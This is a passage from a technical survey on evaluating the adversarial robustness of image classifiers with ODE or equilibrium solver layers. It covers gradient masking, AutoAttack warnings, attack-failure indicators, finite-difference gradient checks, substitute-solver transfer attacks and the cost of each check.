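The noise seemed to add almost ten points of robustness to ResNet-50 but actually removed at least six. All 16 combinations of network, noise type and limit showed the same reversal, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues rely on the original paper for the claim that PNI passed the checklist, and did not repeat the five tests on their own, larger networks. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but note that even this may not reveal every case. EOT would help with random purifiers, but it cannot correct an adjoint gradient that is wrong in every draw.

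### Automatic warnings

AutoAttack prints a warning when Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the three gradient-based attacks have run. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues added the warning in *RobustBench* because of one model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square from 30 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.40%. The warning is sensitive, since its threshold corresponds to only 20 images in a test set of 10,000. But it appears only if Square succeeds on images that the other attacks missed, and Square may be too weak to do so.

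Other AutoAttack warnings concern models that break RobustBench's entry rules. The leaderboard excludes three types of model:

- Models whose gradients are zero for most inputs, because gradient-based attacks cannot start.
- Random models, because randomness makes gradients noisy, EOT is not always enough, and the decision on one image can change between runs.
- Models that run an optimisation loop for each input, because differentiating through the loop is difficult or very expensive.

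Diffusion purifiers with random noise clearly fall under the second rule. The third rule fits solvers less well, because a neural ODE repeats a calculation without optimising anything. RobustBench lists a SODEF model, but Croce and colleagues grouped SODEF with the test-time defences that AutoAttack was not designed for. A model's presence on the leaderboard therefore does not mean that AutoAttack had a reliable gradient for its solver.

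Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) developed six indicators for examining the attack itself in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They designed the indicators for attacks in general, but these can also detect some solver faults.

| Indicator | Triggers when | Solver fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is exactly zero or its calculation fails | Contraction that makes the gradient round to zero |
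| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% on average within a distance of 0.001 | Large jumps between step sequences |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial image but returns a different one | None, since this is an error in the attack code |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the attack's progress comes in its last ten steps | Slow progress with a noisy gradient |
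| Transfer failure | An image fools the substitute but not the target | A substitute solver that behaves too differently |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails without any limit | A gradient that keeps pointing the wrong way |

Each indicator has a suggested remedy. For k-Winners-Take-All, a defence with a very jagged loss, Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 nearby points, ran more steps and kept the best image found. Robust accuracy on 100 images fell from 67% to 9%. APGD without the averaging had left robust accuracy at 28% to 35%. The same averaging could also help when an adaptive solver's output has many small jumps.

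The indicators can miss a smooth gradient of the wrong function. In the earlier example of one Euler step with an adjoint gradient, the output is −0.5x, so the true gradient is −0.5, but the supplied gradient is +0.223. Because the supplied gradient exists and the loss is smooth, only the attack without a perturbation limit would reveal the problem. That indicator may also give false alarms. It triggered on six published robust models, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that those evaluations were unreliable. But an attack can get stuck in a flat region far from the original image and still be effective at perturbations up to 8/255.

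A simpler measure comes closer to suiting solver-based models. *Slope* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) compares the increase in loss that the gradient predicts for one attack step with the actual increase. In the Euler example, the adjoint gradient predicts that a step from 0.9 to 1.1 will raise the output by 0.045, but the step lowers it by 0.1.

An evaluator can also test an attack on a problem with a known answer. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering a network to guarantee that an adversarial input exists, then checking whether the attack finds it. The test could have revealed weak evaluations for 11 of 13 defences that other attacks had broken. It suits networks that end in a linear layer, as SODEF does. An evaluator could pick a random image within the perturbation limit and replace only the last layer with one that separates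 this image from the original. The solver stays in place, so an attack with a bad solver gradient may fail the test. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the planted input may be easier to find than a natural one.

None of these tools replaces an attack designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose designers had already tried to adapt their attacks to the defence. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such attacks cannot be automated.

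### Comparing the gradient with the deployed function

For a solver-based network, the first test should be whether the supplied gradient matches the function that the network computes. The evaluator fixes the solver settings, number format and any random seed, since changing them changes the function. For an image x, a direction v of length 1 and a small width h, two runs of the network give the finite difference

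D(h) = (L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)) / (2h)

If g is the gradient of the deployed function, D(h) should be close to g · v. The width h matters because, as Bi and Chia explain, the error from curvature grows like h², while the rounding error grows like 1/h as h shrinks. For a loss and derivatives of ordinary size, the two errors balance at a width of about 0.004 in single precision and 0.000005 in double precision. An evaluator should therefore try several widths, including the size of the attack's own step.

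A difference along the sign of g tests the step that PGD takes, and differences along random directions test the whole gradient. If G is the true gradient and the image has n pixel values, the average of D² over random directions is ‖G‖²/n. Fifty random directions are enough to estimate ‖G‖ to within roughly 10%. One more difference, along g itself, equals ‖G‖ times the cosine of the angle between g and G, so dividing it by the estimate of ‖G‖ gives the cosine. These 51 differences take 102 runs of the network per width.

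PGD can succeed despite a low cosine, but if the loss falls along PGD's own step, the attack is moving the wrong way.

Three single-number examples from earlier show how to read the results. The first is the layer with a jump, tested at x = 0.95. The second is one fixed Euler step with an adjoint gradient. The third is dy/dt = y − y³, run to T = 20 in single precision and tested at x = 0.1. For simplicity, the table uses the output in place of the loss.

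| | Jump at x = 1 | Adjoint gradient | Vanishing gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied gradient | −0.50 | +0.22 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Finite difference, h = 0.01 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Finite difference, h = 0.15 | +1.56 | −0.50 | +6.67 |

In the first column, the gradient is correct over short distances but misleading at the scale of an attack. To confirm that the solver's steps are responsible, the evaluator can record the step lengths at x and force the solver to reuse them at x + hv and x − hv. If the finite difference then returns to −0.50, the change in steps caused the disagreement.

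In the second column, the finite differences are stable but do not match the supplied gradient, so that gradient is for a different function. In the third, the output hardly changes over short distances, but another class is within reach. Double precision, a different loss or larger trial steps may help in that case.

Finite differences that change erratically at small widths suggest rounding errors or many small jumps. A jump of 0.0006 adds 0.3 to the estimated slope at h = 0.001, but only 0.003 at h = 0.1. Repeating the test in double precision should remove the rounding errors but leave the jumps. If the gradient and the finite differences agree at every width, the gradient is probably sound, so a failed attack probably has another cause.

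### Gradient tests built for training

*GradRepair-ODE*, the paper by Bi and Chia, uses similar tests to decide whether a training step is safe. Their method computes the gradient in several ways, such as with coarser and finer solver steps, and measures how far two results g₁ and g₂ disagree in direction:

1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ · ‖g₂‖)

It also measures disagreement in length, and compares each gradient with a finite difference:

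|g · v − D(h)| / |D(h)|

If two gradients differ by a distance d, at least one of them is off by d/2 or more. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both gradients can be wrong in the same way. On the Robertson equations, a model of chemical reactions with very different speeds, the coarse and finer gradients both pointed exactly opposite to a strict reference. Comparing only these two would have missed the error, but the finite-difference test detected it.

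Across the six systems, ordinary training accepted 37 updates that the method classed as unsafe, while training with the full method accepted none. When Bi and Chia left out the finite-difference evidence, the method accepted 18 unsafe updates, apparently all from the bouncing ball, whose equation has a discontinuity. The repaired gradients for Robertson and the chaotic Lorenz system matched the reference perfectly. For Robertson this is expected, because the repair was to recompute the gradient with the strict method.

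Bi and Chia built the method for training, so it tests gradients with respect to the weights. An evaluator can apply the same formulas to the input, but should not copy the repair of using a stricter solver, because that moves the gradient towards that of the ideal equation. An attacker also has less reason to reject a doubtful step than someone training the model, because trying it takes one more run of the network and does not damage the model.

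### Changing how the attack computes its gradient

If the network's code uses the adjoint method, the next check is to repeat the attack with gradients back-propagated through the solver's actual steps. For an equilibrium model, this means differentiating through every iteration, including the updates to Broyden's matrix. A clear drop in accuracy under attack shows that the adjoint gradient had masked adversarial inputs. If accuracy does not change, the adjoint gradient was probably good enough, or both gradients fail for another reason. If accuracy rises, the earlier, lower figure is still the better estimate, because both attacks give upper estimates of robust accuracy.

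Checkpointing code needs its own test, because Kassis and colleagues found errors in gradients that were supposed to be exact. On a shortened run that fits in memory, the checkpointed gradient should equal the ordinary back-propagated gradient up to rounding error.

For an adaptive solver, the evaluator should then compare two versions of the attack, one that differentiates through the step-size rule and one that treats the step lengths as constants when differentiating. In both, the solver still chooses new steps at every attack iteration. If the version that treats them as constants succeeds more often, derivatives of the step-size rule were probably disturbing the attack. If it succeeds less often, the changes in step length contain information that the attacker needs. This second outcome is more likely at a loose tolerance. At a tight tolerance, the two versions should give similar results,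 so a large difference is a reason to inspect the code.

### Attacking through another solver

An attack through another solver, like the one proposed for SOBlock, can reveal masking even when the evaluator does not know its cause. The evaluator keeps the trained weights, makes adversarial images with a different solver or tolerance, and tests them on the original network. A fixed-step method such as RK4 works well because it cannot switch between step sequences. Before the attack, the two versions of the network should give nearly the same class scores on clean images and on images with small random changes.

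The substitute can supply only the gradient, as in BPDA, or replace the original solver until the final test, as in a full transfer attack. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can help even when a network is differentiable. They found that replacing a component on both the forward and backward passes was much less effective in some cases, so BPDA is the better starting point. A full transfer attack is still worth trying when the original solver is slow.

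Suppose a network with an adaptive solver keeps 60% accuracy under direct PGD, but only 12% when PGD uses gradients from a fixed-step solver. Then at least 48 points of the 60% were measurement error. If the fixed-step gradients don't lower accuracy further, the result is harder to interpret, because the fixed-step solver may be too different from the adaptive one, or the weights or the loss may mask the gradient under both solvers.

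To find out whether the solver also changed the model, the evaluator runs the strongest available attack against each version separately. If both versions fall to about 11%, they appear about equally robust, and the solver mainly affected the measurement. If the fixed-step version falls to 11% but the adaptive one stays at 40% under every attack, the solver may have made the network more robust, or the attacks may still be missing something on the adaptive version. The evaluator would then need a certificate or a finer search on a few images to tell which.

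### Varying the rest of the attack

Changing one setting at a time on the same weights helps separate the remaining causes. Tightening the tolerance should shrink jumps, but it will not restore a gradient that vanishes in the exact solution. The evaluator should also test the resulting images at the original tolerance.

More PGD steps help if the attack was slow, and smaller steps help if the gradient is valid only over short distances. A plateau is informative only if the image has moved well away from its starting point. On the equilibrium model that had not reached its fixed point, 1,000 steps worked no better than ten because the gradient was wrong throughout. Random starting points can help the attack leave a flat region or cross a jump.

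Switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to CW, or dividing the logits by a constant, tests for overconfidence. In Pintor and colleagues' test of defensive distillation, accuracy under APGD was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with a loss based on logits. If a solver-based network shows the same difference, the cross-entropy attack was missing adversarial inputs. The solver may still be masking gradients as well.

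The next check is to run gradient-free attacks. If they break images that survived the gradient-based attacks, the gradients are suspect, as happened with the Square attack on SODEF. If they fail, the evaluator should check that they work on an ordinary network with the same perturbation limit and number of queries. If the model is random, a test with a fixed seed separates the effect of randomness from that of the solver. Croce and colleagues did this for some of the defences they tested.

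Good sources for transfer attacks include the same architecture trained from a different random initialisation and, where one exists, the network without its solver layer. The source networks in Zakwan and colleagues' transfer test lacked the contraction penalty, which made the test less demanding. The attack should keep raising the loss after the network first misclassifies the input, as in Croce and colleagues' test of SODEF. The network without the solver layer is also the right baseline. In Croce and colleagues' study, four of the nine defences were less robust than the networks they had been added to.

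### What the checks cost

The finite-difference test takes little enough computation to run before any large attack. The table gives the approximate computation for one image, assuming a gradient takes as long as three ordinary runs of the network. The figure for Square is the number of queries in standard AutoAttack.

| Check | Network runs per image |
|---|---|
| Finite differences, 51 directions and three widths | 306 |
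| PGD, 100 steps | 300 |
| PGD, 100 steps, with checkpointing | 400 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random draws per step | 6,000 |
| Square | 5,000 |
| Random search | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Testing the gradient on ten images therefore takes fewer runs than one full Square attack on a single image. A slow solver multiplies the time needed for every row. In Croce and colleagues' study, the defence made classification take between 2 and 518 times as long. If an ordinary network needs a millisecond per image, Square on 1,000 images takes about 83 minutes. With a defence that is 518 times slower, it takes 30 days.

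Bi and Chia report that repairing gradients took 9.3 times as many function evaluations for the Lorenz system and 301 times as many for Robertson. They give a factor of 1.0 for systems that needed no repair, which apparently leaves out the computation used by the tests themselves.

Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues. Published code for a solver-based model should therefore include the trained weights, the solver library's version, the tolerances and the method used to compute the gradient. SOBlock's evaluation is still hard to interpret partly because the paper does not state how the gradient was computed.

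### Why failed attacks never prove robustness

Showing that a network is robust on an image requires ruling out every allowed change, but an attack tries only a tiny share of them. Even a perfect gradient describes the function only near the current point, as in the example with the jump at x = 1.

More testing does not remove this problem. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker looks for one deliberately. Attacks search much better than random tests, but different attacks can miss the same failures. If ten attacks use the same faulty solver gradient and all fail, the other nine add little evidence of robustness beyond the first.

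A network that passes all these checks has a more credible score because the evaluator has ruled out particular errors, but the score is still an upper estimate. Carlini and colleagues point out that even the usual proofs of robustness apply only to a specific set of images and give no guarantee for a new one.
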